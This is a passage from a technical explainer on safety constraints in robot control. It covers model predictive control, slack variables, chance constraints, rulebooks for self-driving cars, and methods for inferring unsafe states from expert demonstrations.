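A controller is *recursively feasible* if having a feasible plan now guarantees that it will have one at every later step. Designers usually achieve this by requiring each plan to end in a *control-invariant set*, a set of permitted states in which the machine can stay indefinitely with its available controls. At the next step, the controller can always follow the rest of its old plan and add one more control that keeps the machine in the set. For the car, one such set is all states at least $v^2/10$ from the wall, where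 $v$ is the speed, because full braking from any of them stops the car in time. With this requirement, the car has to start braking within the next five metres.

The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) points out that a wrong prediction or an outside disturbance can make a feasible problem infeasible by the next sample. Control-invariant sets are also extremely hard to compute for nonlinear systems, according to *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025). Numerical methods can approximate them, but *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) notes that the approximation is generally not invariant, so the guarantee no longer applies.

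Engineers therefore often add *slack variables*, a technique for which recent papers still cite Kerrigan and Maciejowski's *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (2000). If the constraint is $g(x_i)\le 0$ at every step $i$, the softened problem is

$$
\text{minimise}\quad J+w\sum_i s_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad g(x_i)\le s_i,\quad s_i\ge 0.
$$

The slack $s_i$ is the amount by which the plan exceeds the limit at step $i$, and $w$ is the penalty per unit of slack. For the car 30 metres from the wall, full braking needs the least slack. With a high enough $w$, the planner will brake fully, and the car will hit the wall at 10 metres per second instead of 20.

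Slack with a large enough weight is an exact penalty, so the planner uses it only when no plan satisfies all the constraints. For the controller in *BP-MPC* (2023), the softened problem has the same solution as the hard one if the hard one has a solution and the weight exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier. The paper softens only the limits on states, because a controller can always obey the limits on its own commands.

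Infeasibility is a good reason to have a fallback, but a weak reason to let a planner trade safety for speed. Positive slack also shows when the fallback was needed. *Contract-based hierarchical control using predictive feasibility value functions* (2025) uses positive slack in a lower-level controller to identify the combinations of state and target that controller cannot handle, then limits what a higher-level controller may request accordingly.

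Adding slack to a constraint lets the controller keep issuing commands, but it does not make the machine safe. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* and *Beyond Terminal Constraints* warn that if a designer softens the requirement that each plan end in a particular set of states, the machine may leave that set and later violate the original constraint. *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control With Robust Stability Guarantees* reports that standard softening cannot guarantee stability either, and proposes a version that can.

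### When disturbances are random

Suppose gusts of wind push a drone sideways by a normally distributed amount. This amount has no maximum, so a strong enough gust could push the drone into a wall however far away it flies. No policy has zero probability of contact, so a hard constraint against contact is infeasible. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, consider hard constraints inadequate in random environments for this reason.

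A designer can instead limit the probability of contact or the expected number of contacts. Either way, the limit has to allow for the length of the flight. If a flight has 1,000 steps and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of contact, the probability of at least one contact is

$$
1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63,
$$

and the expected number of contacts is 1. To keep the risk for the whole flight below 1 per cent, the risk per step has to be about 1 in 100,000. If the sideways error has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the drone needs a margin of 31 centimetres for the looser limit and 43 for the stricter one. An extra 12 centimetres therefore cuts the risk per step by a factor of 100, but no finite margin brings it to zero.

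This change keeps much of the strictness of a hard constraint. The planner still rejects every plan that exceeds the 1 per cent limit, whatever the plan would gain, and other people can still check the limit. If gusts have a known maximum, the designer can keep the absolute rule and plan for the worst gust. For disturbances without a maximum, *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2022) bounds the cumulative violation. Its controller may plan from a state slightly different from the measured one, with a penalty for the difference.

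### When rules conflict

A driver who finds an obstacle ahead and has no room to stop may have to cross a double solid line to avoid it. If the rules against collisions and against crossing the line are both hard constraints, no plan is feasible. If only the rule against collisions is hard, the designer still has to decide how much weight to give the rule against crossing the line.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy handled such conflicts. Each rule in a *rulebook* is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. The designers rank the rules by priority. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ violates less. When every rule has its own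 rank, the planner compares outcomes on the top rule first and uses each lower rule only to break ties. Rulebooks have "no concept of infeasibility", because even if all the options are terrible, one of them is the least bad.

A weighted sum can give a different answer from a rulebook that ranks collisions first. Suppose the car can either stay in its lane and clip the obstacle at 0.5 metres per second, or spend six seconds across the line. The rulebook sends it across the line. With a weight of 10 per metre per second of impact and 1 per second across the line, the totals are 5 and 6, so under the weighted sum the car clips the obstacle. Raising the collision weight to 100 would send the car across the line in this case, but it would still clip the obstacle if the impact were at 0.05 metres per second. If impacts can be arbitrarily gentle, no finite weight reproduces the ranking in every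 case.

The drawback of strict ranking is that the car would cross the line for any length of time to make an unavoidable impact very slightly gentler. Designers using rulebooks can avoid this by giving two rules equal rank and combining them in a weighted sum.

The ranking of rules can also determine which vehicle the car hits. In a planning test for nuTonomy's research car, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead and approached at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at only 3.5 metres per second squared, so it could not avoid a collision. When one rule covered all collisions, the planner swerved into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those that others caused, the planner stayed in its lane and hit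 the vehicle driving the wrong way, at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues argue that public debate and regulation should settle such priorities, not engineers. Their production system had about 15 rules, and they estimated that fully covering the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

A top-ranked rule works like a hard constraint whenever some plan satisfies it. *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (2025) combines ranking with hard constraints in predictive control. Its definition of safety lets some constraints exceed their limits by a bounded amount but requires others to hold exactly, and the controller remains recursively feasible under the paper's assumptions.

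Rulebooks are a harder test for constraint learning. Censi and colleagues write the safety rules at the top by hand and learn only some of the lower ones from data, so that bad data cannot compromise safety. Demonstrations also reveal little about which rules take priority. If no recorded driver ever had to cross a solid line, the data support a rule against crossing but provide no evidence that a collision would be worse.

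### When the expert breaks the rule

If one recorded driver did cross the line to avoid a crash, a strict learner would make the opposite mistake and treat crossing as permitted, because it assumes that every demonstrated state is safe. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) requires any learned constraint to permit every demonstrated state, and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) does the same for constraints whose general form is known.

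Suppose an expert carries a cup over the 30-centimetre vase twenty times, clearing it nineteen times and knocking it over once, at 28 centimetres. A strict learner has to set the minimum safe height at 28 centimetres or less, however many careful carries the data includes. Since lifting takes effort, the planner will go no higher than that minimum, so it will knock the vase over on every run.

The careful carries are evidence against a 28-centimetre limit, because they would have wasted effort if that were the real limit. But when the constraint's form is known, Zhang and colleagues' method only minimises this mismatch, while it requires every demonstrated state to be safe, so the one bad carry sets the limit. Their neural-network version only penalises a constraint that marks demonstrated states as unsafe, so it can tolerate some errors in the demonstrations.

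Probabilistic learners can be just as brittle. In Scobee and Sastry's formulation, a hard constraint gives zero probability to any trajectory that breaks it, so a single violation among the demonstrations rules out the true constraint. Practical versions avoid this by giving each action a degree of permissibility between 0 and 1, but violations still affect them.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of violations in the demonstrations by adding random actions to those of simulated robots, so that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the trajectories contained a violation. As this share rose, the learned policies violated the true constraint much more often and earned less reward before violating it. Two methods that train a classifier to tell expert behaviour from other behaviour were especially vulnerable. A maximum-entropy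 method that builds on Scobee and Sastry's was the most robust, but its performance also dropped sharply at 80 per cent.

Gaurav and colleagues respond by learning a soft constraint, which an expert can exceed on some runs and still satisfy on average.

Their method takes the reward as known and the budget $\beta$ as fixed, and it learns a function $c$ that gives each state and action a violation cost. Let $R(\pi)$ and $C(\pi)$ be the expected discounted totals of reward and violation cost under policy $\pi$, and let $\pi_E$ be the expert's policy. The method starts with an empty list of policies $\Pi$ and alternates between two steps:

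$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{add to }\Pi:\quad & \arg\max_\pi\ R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le\beta,\\
\text{update }c:\quad & \arg\max_c\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ C(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi_E)\le\beta.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first step finds the policy that earns the most reward under the current constraint. The second raises the violation cost of the policies on the list while keeping the expert within the budget. Policies that earn more than the expert gradually become infeasible, until the expert's policy is the best one left.

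Gaurav and colleagues prove that this process ends with a policy that generates the same trajectories as the expert's, assuming there are finitely many policies and no other policy earns exactly the expert's reward. The theorem does not guarantee that the learned constraint is the right one, because its proof relies on a violation cost proportional to the reward, which in effect forbids earning more than the expert. Such a constraint would reproduce the expert's behaviour on the training task without identifying anything dangerous.

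The practical algorithm does not keep the guarantee. It replaces the minimum over policies with an average that gives more weight to the policies least like the expert's, and it keeps the expert within the budget by penalising only the amount over budget.

This algorithm recovered the known constraint more accurately than both alternatives in all six simulated environments. Its mean squared error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.02 and 0.08. An adaptation of an imitation-learning method had errors between 0.12 and 0.31, and the original inverse constrained reinforcement learning method had errors between 0.11 and 0.41, though the researchers say the original method may have needed more tuning. The new algorithm also matched the expert's behaviour most closely in five of the six environments.

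The method learned from about 100 recorded highway trajectories that the required gap between cars grows with speed, from 60–80 metres at 20 metres per second to 125–150 metres near 40 metres per second. This is plausible, but nobody knows the drivers' true constraint.

A soft constraint can be necessary. In one simulated task, a cart balancing a pole could start inside the penalised region and have to move out of it, which would have made a hard constraint infeasible from the first step. Random movement did not always increase the error. On a small grid where the machine sometimes slipped in a random direction, the error fell from 0.08 with no slipping to 0.02 with a 10 per cent chance of slipping, because the expert's demonstrations covered more states. The error was back at 0.08 with a 50 per cent chance.

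These results don't show that the method works when the expert breaks the rule more often than the budget allows. Gaurav and colleagues generated their simulated demonstrations so that the average violation stayed within the budget, and they expect the method to learn a different constraint from suboptimal demonstrations. The designer also has to choose the budget. In the vase example, a budget of 0.05 accidents per run is consistent with the true 30-centimetre limit, since the expert had one accident in twenty runs. A budget of 0.2 would let the learner treat three of the careful carries as accidents too. On the grid tasks, larger budgets made the method mark more states as costly.

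A designer can use a learning algorithm that tolerates violations in the demonstrations and still prohibit the machine from committing them. If the algorithm infers a limit of 30 centimetres, for example, the planner can enforce that limit as a hard constraint.

### Deciding which requirements should be hard

A designer can decide whether a requirement should be hard by imagining the worst situation the machine might plausibly face and asking whether it could still comply and whether it should. Motor limits clearly qualify, because the machine cannot exceed them. *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance* distinguishes such physical limits from performance constraints, which designers can usually soften and often should, because hard constraints can make a controller unstable.

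A hard constraint against crossing a solid line fails because a car should sometimes cross one. Similarly, a ban on touching a vase works for a robot arm in an empty kitchen, but if someone leans into the arm's path, the arm should hit the vase rather than the person. The rule protecting the vase should therefore have lower priority than the rule protecting people.

Even a rule against hitting people can be impossible to obey, since a person may walk into a moving robot arm. The designer can instead put the hard constraint on something the arm controls, such as its speed, and limit it near people so that the arm can stop within a set distance. If someone gets closer than that, the arm still needs a fallback, such as braking as hard as it can.

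## How can demonstrations that are all safe show what is unsafe?

Safe demonstrations reveal unsafe states through the expert's detours. Suppose an operator wants to steer a delivery robot along the shortest safe route between two desks. The operator drives it 6 metres along one wall and 8 metres along the next, 14 in total, although the straight line across the floor is only 10 metres. The robot can drive in a straight line, and the map shows nothing in the way. At least one point on that line must therefore be unsafe, even though the operator never went there or labelled anything as unsafe.

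Chou and colleagues built their 2018 method on this inference. For an optimal demonstration $\xi^*$ with cost $J(\xi^*)$, consider the set

$$
\mathcal{T}(\xi^*)=\{\xi\ :\ J(\xi)<J(\xi^*),\ \ x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t),\ \ u_t\in\mathcal{U},\ \ x_1=x_{\text{start}},\ \ x_T=x_{\text{goal}}\}.
$$

Every trajectory in this set meets all the known requirements and has a lower cost than the demonstration $\xi^*$. If one of them also satisfied the unknown constraint, $\xi^*$ would not be optimal. Each of them must therefore visit at least one unsafe state.

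### What has to be known already

The argument depends on knowing what the operator was minimising, the robot's dynamics and control limits, and the start and goal. An error in any of these can make safe floor look unsafe. If the operator was minimising time and a thick carpet in the middle of the room slows the robot, the long way round may have been faster. If the robot can only drive parallel to the walls, its shortest route is 14 metres, so the detour isn't evidence that the straight line crosses unsafe floor.

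The expert must also be close to optimal. If a demonstration's cost may be up to $1+\delta$ times that of the best safe trajectory, only trajectories with a cost below $J(\xi^*)/(1+\delta)$ are certain to be unsafe. With $\delta=0.1$, the threshold for the delivery robot is 12.7 metres, so the 10-metre line is still certain to be unsafe. With $\delta=0.5$, the threshold is 9.3 metres. No route between the desks is that short, so we learn nothing about the floor from the demonstration. The bound is relative to the best of all safe trajectories, so the guarantee does not cover an expert whose route is only better than similar routes.

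Later work has relaxed the requirement to know the dynamics. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) requires only a simulator that returns the trajectory produced by a given sequence of controls. Zhang and colleagues replace the simulator with a model of the dynamics fitted to the demonstrations. They use this model to generate higher-reward trajectories near the demonstrated ones, which serve as examples of unsafe behaviour.

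### Finding the cheaper trajectories

Finding the lower-cost trajectories is the hardest part of the method, because each one is the solution to a planning problem. Chou and colleagues use *hit-and-run sampling*, which treats a trajectory as one point in a space with a coordinate for every state and control. The lower-cost trajectories form a region of that space. The algorithm starts at the demonstration, picks a random direction, and finds how far it can go in that direction without leaving the region. It then moves to a random point on that segment and repeats from there. In the limit, the samples spread evenly over the region.

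The hard part is finding where the line leaves the region. With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the region is an ellipsoid, and solving a quadratic equation gives the ends of the line. Other convex costs need a numerical search. If the region is not convex, the line may leave and re-enter it several times, so the algorithm tries a random point and narrows the interval after every failure. The algorithm also discards samples that exceed the motors' limits. To make the samples reach the goal, it adds a large squared penalty for missing it, which still leaves a very small error.

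Restrictive dynamics make sampling much slower because the region of lower-cost trajectories is very thin, so hit-and-run can take only tiny steps. On a 2017 laptop, sampling 300,000 trajectories took 11.5 minutes for a point that could move freely in a plane. For a car model with a limited turning rate, sampling 10,000 trajectories took two hours.

### Narrowing down the unsafe state

A long lower-cost trajectory is weak evidence about which states are unsafe, because any of its states could be the unsafe one. If the delivery robot's straight line has a waypoint every metre, there are nine waypoints between the desks, and at least one of them is unsafe. Dividing the floor into $G$ cells, each either safe or unsafe, gives $2^G$ candidate unsafe sets. If the nine waypoints lie in different cells, the straight line rules out only 1 in 512 of these candidates, those in which all nine cells are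 safe.

The algorithm therefore also samples short segments. It changes only a few neighbouring waypoints in the demonstration and checks whether this improves the task objective. If changing a single waypoint improves it, the new waypoint must be unsafe, because the expert visited all the others. This one trajectory rules out half of the candidates.

Sampling a segment separately is valid if lowering the cost of any segment also lowers the cost of the whole trajectory. Costs that add up over time steps, such as distance or energy, have this property. For other costs, the algorithm has to check the cost of the full trajectory.

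### The integer program

The next step is to find an unsafe set that agrees with both the demonstrations and the cheaper trajectories. Let $o_i$ be 1 if cell $i$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. With demonstrations $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$ and sampled cheaper trajectories $\xi'_1,\dots,\xi'_M$, the problem is to

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{find}\quad & o_1,\dots,o_G\in\{0,1\}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{i\in\xi_j}o_i=0\quad\text{for every demonstration } \xi_j,\\
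& \sum_{i\in\xi'_k}o_i\ge 1\quad\text{for every cheaper trajectory } \xi'_k,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $i\in\xi$ means that trajectory $\xi$ visits cell $i$. A demonstration contains no unsafe cells, and a cheaper trajectory contains at least one.

Combining the two kinds of evidence can identify unsafe cells. If a trajectory with a lower objective value than a demonstration crosses cells A, B and C, at least one of them is unsafe, but this trajectory alone doesn't show which. If other demonstrations pass through A and C, those cells are safe, so B must be unsafe. A demonstration can therefore help locate an obstacle even if it never came near the obstacle's edge.

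Many unsafe sets may solve the program. To check whether a cell is unsafe in all of them, the algorithm adds the requirement that the cell is safe and solves the program again. If no solution remains, the cell is guaranteed unsafe. This takes one run per unvisited cell, and the runs can be done in parallel. A designer who wants a single complete map can instead look for the solution that best fits a prior expectation, such as that neighbouring cells are usually alike. The resulting map may be more accurate overall, but the cells it marks unsafe are not guaranteed to be unsafe.

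Researchers still use this kind of program. *DEMONSTRATE* poses the same two requirements for a robot controller, with simulated trajectories as the unsafe examples.

### A grid of 25 cells

Chou and colleagues illustrate the method on a 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe set. The expert can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells and takes the shortest safe path from start to goal. Before any demonstrations, there are $2^{25}$ candidate unsafe sets, or about 33.6 million. The grid is small enough for the researchers to list every trajectory shorter than the expert's instead of sampling them.

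| Demonstrations | Candidates left by the safe cells alone | Candidates left when cheaper trajectories are added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The middle column counts the candidates that remain if we use only the fact that visited cells are safe. Four demonstrations leave 256 candidates, which is $2^8$, so they visited 17 cells and missed eight. Without the lower-cost trajectories, any combination of those eight cells could be unsafe, including none of them.

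The lower-cost trajectories reduce the 256 candidates to three. The same six cells are unsafe in all three. At least one of the other two cells is also unsafe, but the trajectories don't show which one, or whether both are.

More demonstrations would not show whether the two doubtful cells are unsafe. To prove that one of them is, the algorithm needs a shorter trajectory on which every other cell is safe. No start and goal on this grid produce one, because every shortcut through one doubtful cell also goes through the other or through a cell already known to be unsafe. Both cells are in fact part of the U, and the four demonstrations already covered every safe cell on the grid.

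### How deep into the unsafe set can the method see?

The same reasoning limits what the method can learn about any obstacle, however many demonstrations there are. Let $\Delta x$ be the furthest that the state can move in one time step. Chou and colleagues prove that if nothing is known about the constraint's shape, every state that the method can guarantee to be unsafe lies in

$$
\{x\in\mathcal{A}\ :\ \text{the distance from } x \text{ to the boundary of } \mathcal{A} \text{ is at most } \Delta x\}.
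$$

The states that can be proven unsafe lie in a shell one time step deep, just inside the unsafe set. A particular state on a lower-cost trajectory can be proven unsafe only if every other state on that trajectory is known to be safe. The state just before it is therefore safe and at most $\Delta x$ away, so the boundary lies between the two.

If the robot moves at most 10 centimetres per step around a round pillar one metre across, the shell covers 36 per cent of the pillar's floor area. With steps of at most 1 centimetre, it covers 4 per cent. For continuous trajectories, $\Delta x$ shrinks to zero and only the pillar's edge can be guaranteed unsafe.

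The unknown interior is less of a problem when the robot takes short steps. A robot that moves at most $\Delta x$ per step cannot reach the middle of the pillar without first landing in the shell, so a planner that avoids the whole shell also avoids the interior. A robot that takes longer steps could jump over the shell.

However, the theorem gives only an upper limit on what can be learned, and the method often learns less. An expert who walks beside a straight wall is already on the shortest path, so there is no shorter trajectory to compare it with. In a larger U-shaped test, the method could not guarantee that any state along the long straight edges was unsafe, because no shorter path had just one state there. Restrictive dynamics can also limit what the method learns. If only one sequence of controls leads from start to goal, the expert had no alternative, so the demonstration gives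 no information about unsafe states.

Continuous motion adds a complication because the program needs a finite list of states. If a lower-cost trajectory clips an obstacle between two listed states, the program may mark one of those states unsafe although both are safe. The guarantee then holds only for an enlarged version of the obstacle. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, calculate how far the obstacle must be enlarged. For their car model the enlargement was 8.2 units on a map about 8 units across, so the guarantee ruled out hardly any errors. The actual errors were much smaller, with a few safe cells near the obstacle marked unsafe.

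### Assuming a shape

A grid also becomes impractical when the constraint depends on many quantities. A gripper's position and orientation together have six dimensions, so a grid with 20 cells per axis would need 64 million cells. A box in the same space needs only 12 numbers, a lower and an upper limit for each dimension.

In their parametric method, Chou and colleagues therefore assume a constraint family and learn its parameters $\theta$. A function $g(x,\theta)$ is positive if state $x$ is safe and zero or negative if it is unsafe. The program looks for a $\theta$ such that

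$$
\begin{aligned}
& g(x,\theta)>0\quad\text{for every state } x \text{ on every demonstration},\\
& g(x,\theta)\le 0\quad\text{for at least one state } x \text{ on every cheaper trajectory}.
\end{aligned}
$$

If the unsafe set is a box, the problem is still an integer program. For each safe state, the solver chooses a side of the box that the state lies beyond. For each lower-cost trajectory, it chooses a state that lies inside the box.

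Assuming a shape for the unsafe region lets the algorithm draw conclusions about states that no trajectory visited. Suppose a drill can switch directly between speed settings but must avoid one band of speeds at which it shakes violently. The demonstrations include speeds of 30 and 70 revolutions per second, and a trajectory that scores better on the task than the demonstrations reveals that at least one of 45 and 50 is unsafe. The band cannot extend below 30 or above 70, because it would then include a demonstrated speed. Every speed outside that range is therefore guaranteed safe, even if no expert used it. If further evidence shows that both 45 and 55 are unsafe, every speed between them is unsafe too.

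On a grid, neither conclusion would follow, because each cell is independent and only the cells that the demonstrations visited can be guaranteed safe. An assumed shape also changes the learnability limit. The method can then guarantee that a state is unsafe if this follows from the outer shell being unsafe and the assumed shape being right, including for states deep inside the obstacle.

Assuming a shape for the unsafe set can help a lot. On the larger U-shaped problem, the grid method used eleven demonstrations. When Chou and colleagues assumed that the unsafe set consisted of three boxes, they recovered it exactly from six of those eleven. For a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, the 2019 parametric method recovered a box of permitted angular velocities exactly from two demonstrations. A neural network trained on the same trajectories did worse, partly because the restrictive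 dynamics left few trajectories that outperformed the demonstrations to train on. But the researchers had told the parametric method that the constraint was a box, which was correct.

Choosing the right quantity to constrain can help as much as choosing the right shape. In one of the 2018 experiments, a robot on hilly ground would slip wherever the slope was 0.05 or more. Dividing the slope into intervals, instead of dividing the map into cells, allowed the limit to be recovered exactly from a single demonstration. That limit applies to every hill on the map, including those the robot never approached.

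### When the shape is wrong

The guarantees hold for systems with discrete time steps if the assumed family includes the true constraint. Otherwise, the algorithm may guarantee that an unsafe state is safe. Suppose the drill has a second dangerous band, from 90 to 95 revolutions per second, and no demonstration came near it. If the assumed family allows only one band, the evidence around 45 and 50 still implies that everything above 70 is safe, so the algorithm will guarantee that 92 is safe, and nothing in the data contradicts this.

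The opposite error can also occur. If the dangerous bands are 44 to 46 and 54 to 56, an algorithm that assumes there is only one dangerous band will join them and forbid 50, which is safe. A later demonstration at 50 would reveal this mistake, because a single band could no longer fit the data.

Chou and colleagues use such contradictions to choose the number of boxes when it is unknown. Their algorithm starts with one box and adds another whenever the existing ones cannot fit the data. In their U-shaped test, two boxes were enough to fit the first two demonstrations, but those boxes also covered safe space. After the third demonstration, the algorithm had to add a third box, which removed the error. For a diagonal shape that no finite number of upright boxes can match exactly, the algorithm needed three boxes after one demonstration and six after four.

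This procedure finds the fewest boxes that fit the data, which may be fewer than the real constraint needs. Demonstrations cannot rule out other obstacles where the expert had no reason to go. If a designer knows an upper limit on the number of boxes, the algorithm can use that many. Its guarantees will still hold, because it can leave the extra boxes empty, but it can guarantee much less. If the drill may have two dangerous bands, the second could be almost anywhere between the demonstrated speeds or beyond them, so the algorithm cannot guarantee that any undemonstrated speed is safe. Even if 45 and 55 are both unsafe, 50 might be safe because it could lie between two separate bands.

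Some later methods avoid choosing a shape, but they need another assumption instead. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) trains a neural network to learn the boundary between safe and unsafe states. It treats the states on a higher-reward trajectory as unlabelled, since most of them may be safe, and identifies as unsafe those that are farther than a set threshold from every demonstrated state. The user has to choose this threshold. If it is zero, nearly every state that the expert did not visit counts as unsafe, and if it is high, the method can miss real obstacles. The method outperformed its competitors in four test environments, but it may still classify a safe area as unsafe if the expert never needed to go there.

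### Which demonstrations are informative?

In most of these experiments, the researchers deliberately chose demonstrations that came right up to the constraint. When Chou and colleagues repeated the U-shaped test with 35 random pairs of start and goal, the conclusions remained about as accurate, but the guaranteed unsafe region grew more slowly. Many of the random routes never came near the U, so there were few trajectories with a lower objective value to compare them with. The random routes did show that more of the surrounding space was safe.

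An algorithm can also choose the tasks itself. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) picks a state that the current estimate marks as unsafe, then places the start and goal on opposite sides of it, as close to it as possible while keeping both probably safe. An expert who solves that task is likely to pass close to the real boundary. The expert must be available to give more demonstrations, so this doesn't work when the only data are old recordings.

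### Human drivers

People rarely drive the optimal route, so real demonstrations are a harder test than computed ones. Chou and colleagues recorded human steering in a driving simulator, where the task was to get around an orange box and between some trees, and compared drives by the time they took. They treated any alternative that took less than 90 per cent of the recorded drive's time as certainly unsafe. Between 90 and 100 per cent, the assumed probability of being unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0. For a 20-second drive, for example, a 17-second alternative counted as certainly unsafe, and a 19-second one as unsafe with probability 0.5.

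The integer program cannot use probabilities like these, so the researchers replaced the 0 or 1 for each cell with the probability that the cell was unsafe. Cells on the recorded drives had a probability of zero. The probabilities of the cells along each faster alternative had to add up to at least the probability that the alternative was unsafe. The algorithm chose the smoothest map that met these conditions.

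The resulting map had the highest error of all the experiments in the paper, which the researchers expected because some of the labels were probably wrong. Using a 90 per cent threshold means assuming that no driver took more than about 11 per cent longer than necessary. Suppose the best safe drive takes 17 seconds and a person takes 20. A safe alternative of 17.5 seconds then falls below the 18-second threshold, and the algorithm has to place an unsafe cell somewhere along it. A 70 per cent threshold would prevent this error, but the algorithm could then no longer treat alternatives between 14 and 18 seconds as certainly unsafe, including the ones that do hit the box.

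Further demonstrations can correct such errors. If people later drive safely through every cell of a supposedly unsafe route, the two requirements of the integer program contradict each other, and the 2018 method drops that route. The parametric method instead looks for the constraint that explains as many of the supposedly unsafe routes as possible. Chou and colleagues tested this with a person who moved a simulated robot arm in virtual reality, again with a threshold of 90 per cent. The true constraint put no limit on the gripper's rotation about one of its axes, but after four demonstrations the algorithm had inferred a limit. In the fifth, the person turned the gripper almost half a revolution about that axis, which removed most of the error.

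## How are constraints learned from imperfect experts with uncertain costs?

The sampling method assumes that the expert's route is nearly as good as the best safe route. Suppose an operator steers a robot 12 metres round the left of a pillar, when an equally safe route round the right takes 10. Unless the method allows for routes 20 per cent longer than necessary, it will wrongly infer an obstacle on the right. The operator's route is still a *local optimum*, because no small change would shorten it and keep it safe.

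*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) presents a method that requires demonstrations to be only locally optimal. The method uses equations instead of sampled trajectories, and it allows for some uncertainty about the cost the expert was minimising.

### The conditions for a local optimum

Under standard regularity assumptions, a locally optimal trajectory satisfies the KKT conditions. A planner uses them to find a trajectory for a given constraint. Here the trajectory $\xi$ is given, and the unknowns are the constraint's parameters $\theta$ and the Lagrange multipliers. Let $h(\xi)=0$ stand for the known equations, such as the dynamics and the start and goal, $g_k(\xi)\le 0$ for the known limits, such as those of the motors, and $g_\theta(\xi)\le 0$ for the unknown constraint. (Safe states now have a zero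 or negative $g$, the reverse of the sign in the parametric method above.) The conditions are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{feasibility:}\quad & h(\xi)=0,\quad g_k(\xi)\le 0,\quad g_\theta(\xi)\le 0,\\
\text{non-negative multipliers:}\quad & \lambda_k\ge 0,\quad \lambda_\theta\ge 0,\\
\text{complementary slackness:}\quad & \lambda_k\odot g_k(\xi)=0,\quad \lambda_\theta\odot g_\theta(\xi)=0,\\
\text{stationarity:}\quad & \nabla J(\xi)+\lambda_k^\top\nabla g_k(\xi)+\lambda_\theta^\top\nabla g_\theta(\xi)+\nu^\top\nabla h(\xi)=0,
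\end{aligned}
$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

Feasibility means that the demonstration breaks no constraint, known or unknown. The multipliers of the inequality constraints cannot be negative, because loosening a limit never makes the best plan worse. The multipliers $\nu$ of the equality constraints can have either sign. Complementary slackness means that any limit the trajectory does not touch has a multiplier of zero. Stationarity means that the gradients of the dynamics and of the touched limits balance the gradient of the cost. Otherwise, the expert could have lowered the cost with a small change that broke no constraint.

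Some trajectories satisfy all four conditions without being local optima. But every local optimum satisfies them under the true constraint, so the true constraint always remains among the candidates.

### A path with one waypoint

Suppose a drone flies from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$ through a single waypoint $(x,y)$, where $y$ is its height, and there may be a wall halfway. The cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the two segments:

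$$
J=x^2+y^2+(2-x)^2+y^2,\qquad \nabla J=(4x-4,\ 4y).
$$

Without a wall, the best waypoint is $(1,0)$, with a cost of 2. The expert chooses $(1,1)$ instead, with a cost of 4. The gradient there is $(0,4)$, so moving the waypoint down would reduce the cost, and something must have stopped the expert from doing so.

Let the unknown constraint be a minimum height $b$ for the waypoint, so that $g_b=b-y\le 0$, which has the gradient $(0,-1)$. At $(1,1)$ the conditions become

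$$
b\le 1,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda(b-1)=0,\qquad (0,4)+\lambda(0,-1)=(0,0).
$$

Stationarity gives $\lambda=4$. Since this is not zero, complementary slackness requires the waypoint to touch the limit, so $b=1$. The multiplier is also the rate at which the lowest cost changes with the minimum height $b$. That cost is $2+2b^2$, and its derivative at $b=1$ is 4.

If the expert had chosen $(1,0)$, the cost gradient and the multiplier would both have been zero, and we could have concluded only that $b\le 0$. A limit on the sideways position could not explain the choice of $(1,1)$, because the limit's gradient has no vertical component to balance the 4 in the cost gradient. The sampling method would have approached the answer by finding lower-cost waypoints, such as $(1,0.9)$ and then $(1,0.99)$, and marking each one unsafe.

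### Many demonstrations in one program

A real obstacle usually has several sides, and the drone has to be beyond only one of them. Suppose the unsafe set is a box from $\underline{x}$ to $\overline{x}$ and from $\underline{y}$ to $\overline{y}$. To state that a waypoint $(p_x,p_y)$ is outside it, the method introduces four variables $z_1,\dots,z_4$ that are each 0 or 1, and a number $M$ that is larger than any distance on the map:

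$$
\begin{aligned}
& p_x\le \underline{x}+M(1-z_1),\qquad p_x\ge \overline{x}-M(1-z_2),\\
& p_y\le \underline{y}+M(1-z_3),\qquad p_y\ge \overline{y}-M(1-z_4),\\
& z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4\ge 1.
\end{aligned}
$$

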